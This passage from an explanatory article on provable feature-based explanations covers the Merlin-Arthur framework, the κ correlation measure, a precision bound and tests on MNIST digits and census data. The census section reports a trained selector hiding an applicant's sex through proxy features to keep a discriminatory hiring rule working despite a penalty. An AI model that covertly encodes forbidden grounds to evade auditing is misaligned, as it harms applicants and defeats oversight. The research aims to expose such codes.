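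Wäldchen and colleagues call the cause asymmetric feature correlation, κ. It measures how much more a set of features is bunched together in one class than in the other. Among class B pictures with any fish, a given fish appears with probability 1. Among class A pictures with any fish, it appears with probability 1/6. The ratio is 6, and so is κ for this dataset. In general, for a class l, a set of features F and a feature z in F, the ratio is

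κ_l(z, F) = P(x contains z | x is in the other class and contains a feature from F) / P(x contains z | x is in class l and contains a feature from F)

The value of each picture in class l that contains a feature from F is the highest ratio among those features. κ is the average of these values for the worst choice of l and F.

A second theorem uses κ to bound the average precision over the whole dataset, and it doesn't require perfect players:

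average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

ε_c is the share of inputs on which Merlin's piece fails to produce the correct class, and ε_s is the share on which Morgana's piece produces the wrong one, each taken for the class where it is higher. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. α measures Morgana's success in exploiting Merlin's features relative to Merlin's own, so Morgana only has to be about as capable as Merlin.

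In the fish-and-fruit example, ε_c = ε_s = 1/7, κ = 6 and α = B = 1. The lower bound on precision is 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36, and the true precision is 0.5. Wrongly assuming κ = 1 would give a false guarantee of 0.71, which is higher than the true precision.

The guarantee's main weakness is its dependence on κ, which nobody knows how to measure on a complex dataset. It is at most the number of possible features in one input, which grows like 2^d if any set of pixels can be a feature. Even κ = 784 is far too large for a useful guarantee. With error rates of 1% and α = B = 1, the guaranteed precision is 98% if κ = 1 and 10% if κ = 784. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ is small, and conjecture that even where a misleading set of features exists, Merlin would have difficulty finding it.

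#### Tests on digits and census data

They tested this assumption on two pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. Small pieces of these images recur often enough to estimate their precision directly. One piece that Merlin selected from a 4 appears in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 appears in 16 images, all of them 2s. The bound stayed below the measured precision throughout. It was close for large pieces and much looser for very small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to stop identifying one of the two digits. This supports the assumption for two easy tasks, both much simpler than classifying photographs.

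A test on census records is more interesting for an auditor. Wäldchen and colleagues trained the system to accept only men for a job and penalised Merlin for revealing the applicant's sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin signalled the applicant's sex by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the discrimination continued. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin revealed the applicant's sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide the applicant's sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination no longer worked.

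This experiment excluded the marital status and relationship columns from the data. With those columns included, Merlin could use them to signal sex, since both are correlated with it. The guarantee makes a code visible, but people still have to decide whether the features it reveals are acceptable grounds for a decision.

### What each guarantee covers

Each of these guarantees is about a set of features, and often about a special kind of model. None applies to a heat map of attribution values.

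| Method | What is guaranteed | Model it applies to | Cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a verifier | no allowed change to the other features alters the decision | an existing network that the verifier can handle | seconds to hours per image; up to about 230,000 activations |
| Sampling, as in Anchors | with stated confidence, the decision survives a given share of random changes | any model one can query | about a second on small images; cannot rule out rare failures |
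| Smoothing with random masks | revealing up to r more features does not change the class | a smoothed version of a classifier | many masked runs per prediction; small r unless features are coarse |
| Merlin-Arthur | selected features have a minimum average precision, given κ | a classifier trained with both selectors | training three players; tested on pairs of digits and census data |

The limits on scale matter much less for tables than for images. With 14 columns, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them, so Morgana can try them all and play perfectly. A lender that wants provable explanations can also choose an additive model or a small network from the start, whereas a hospital that has already bought a large image classifier can usually get only the sampling guarantee.
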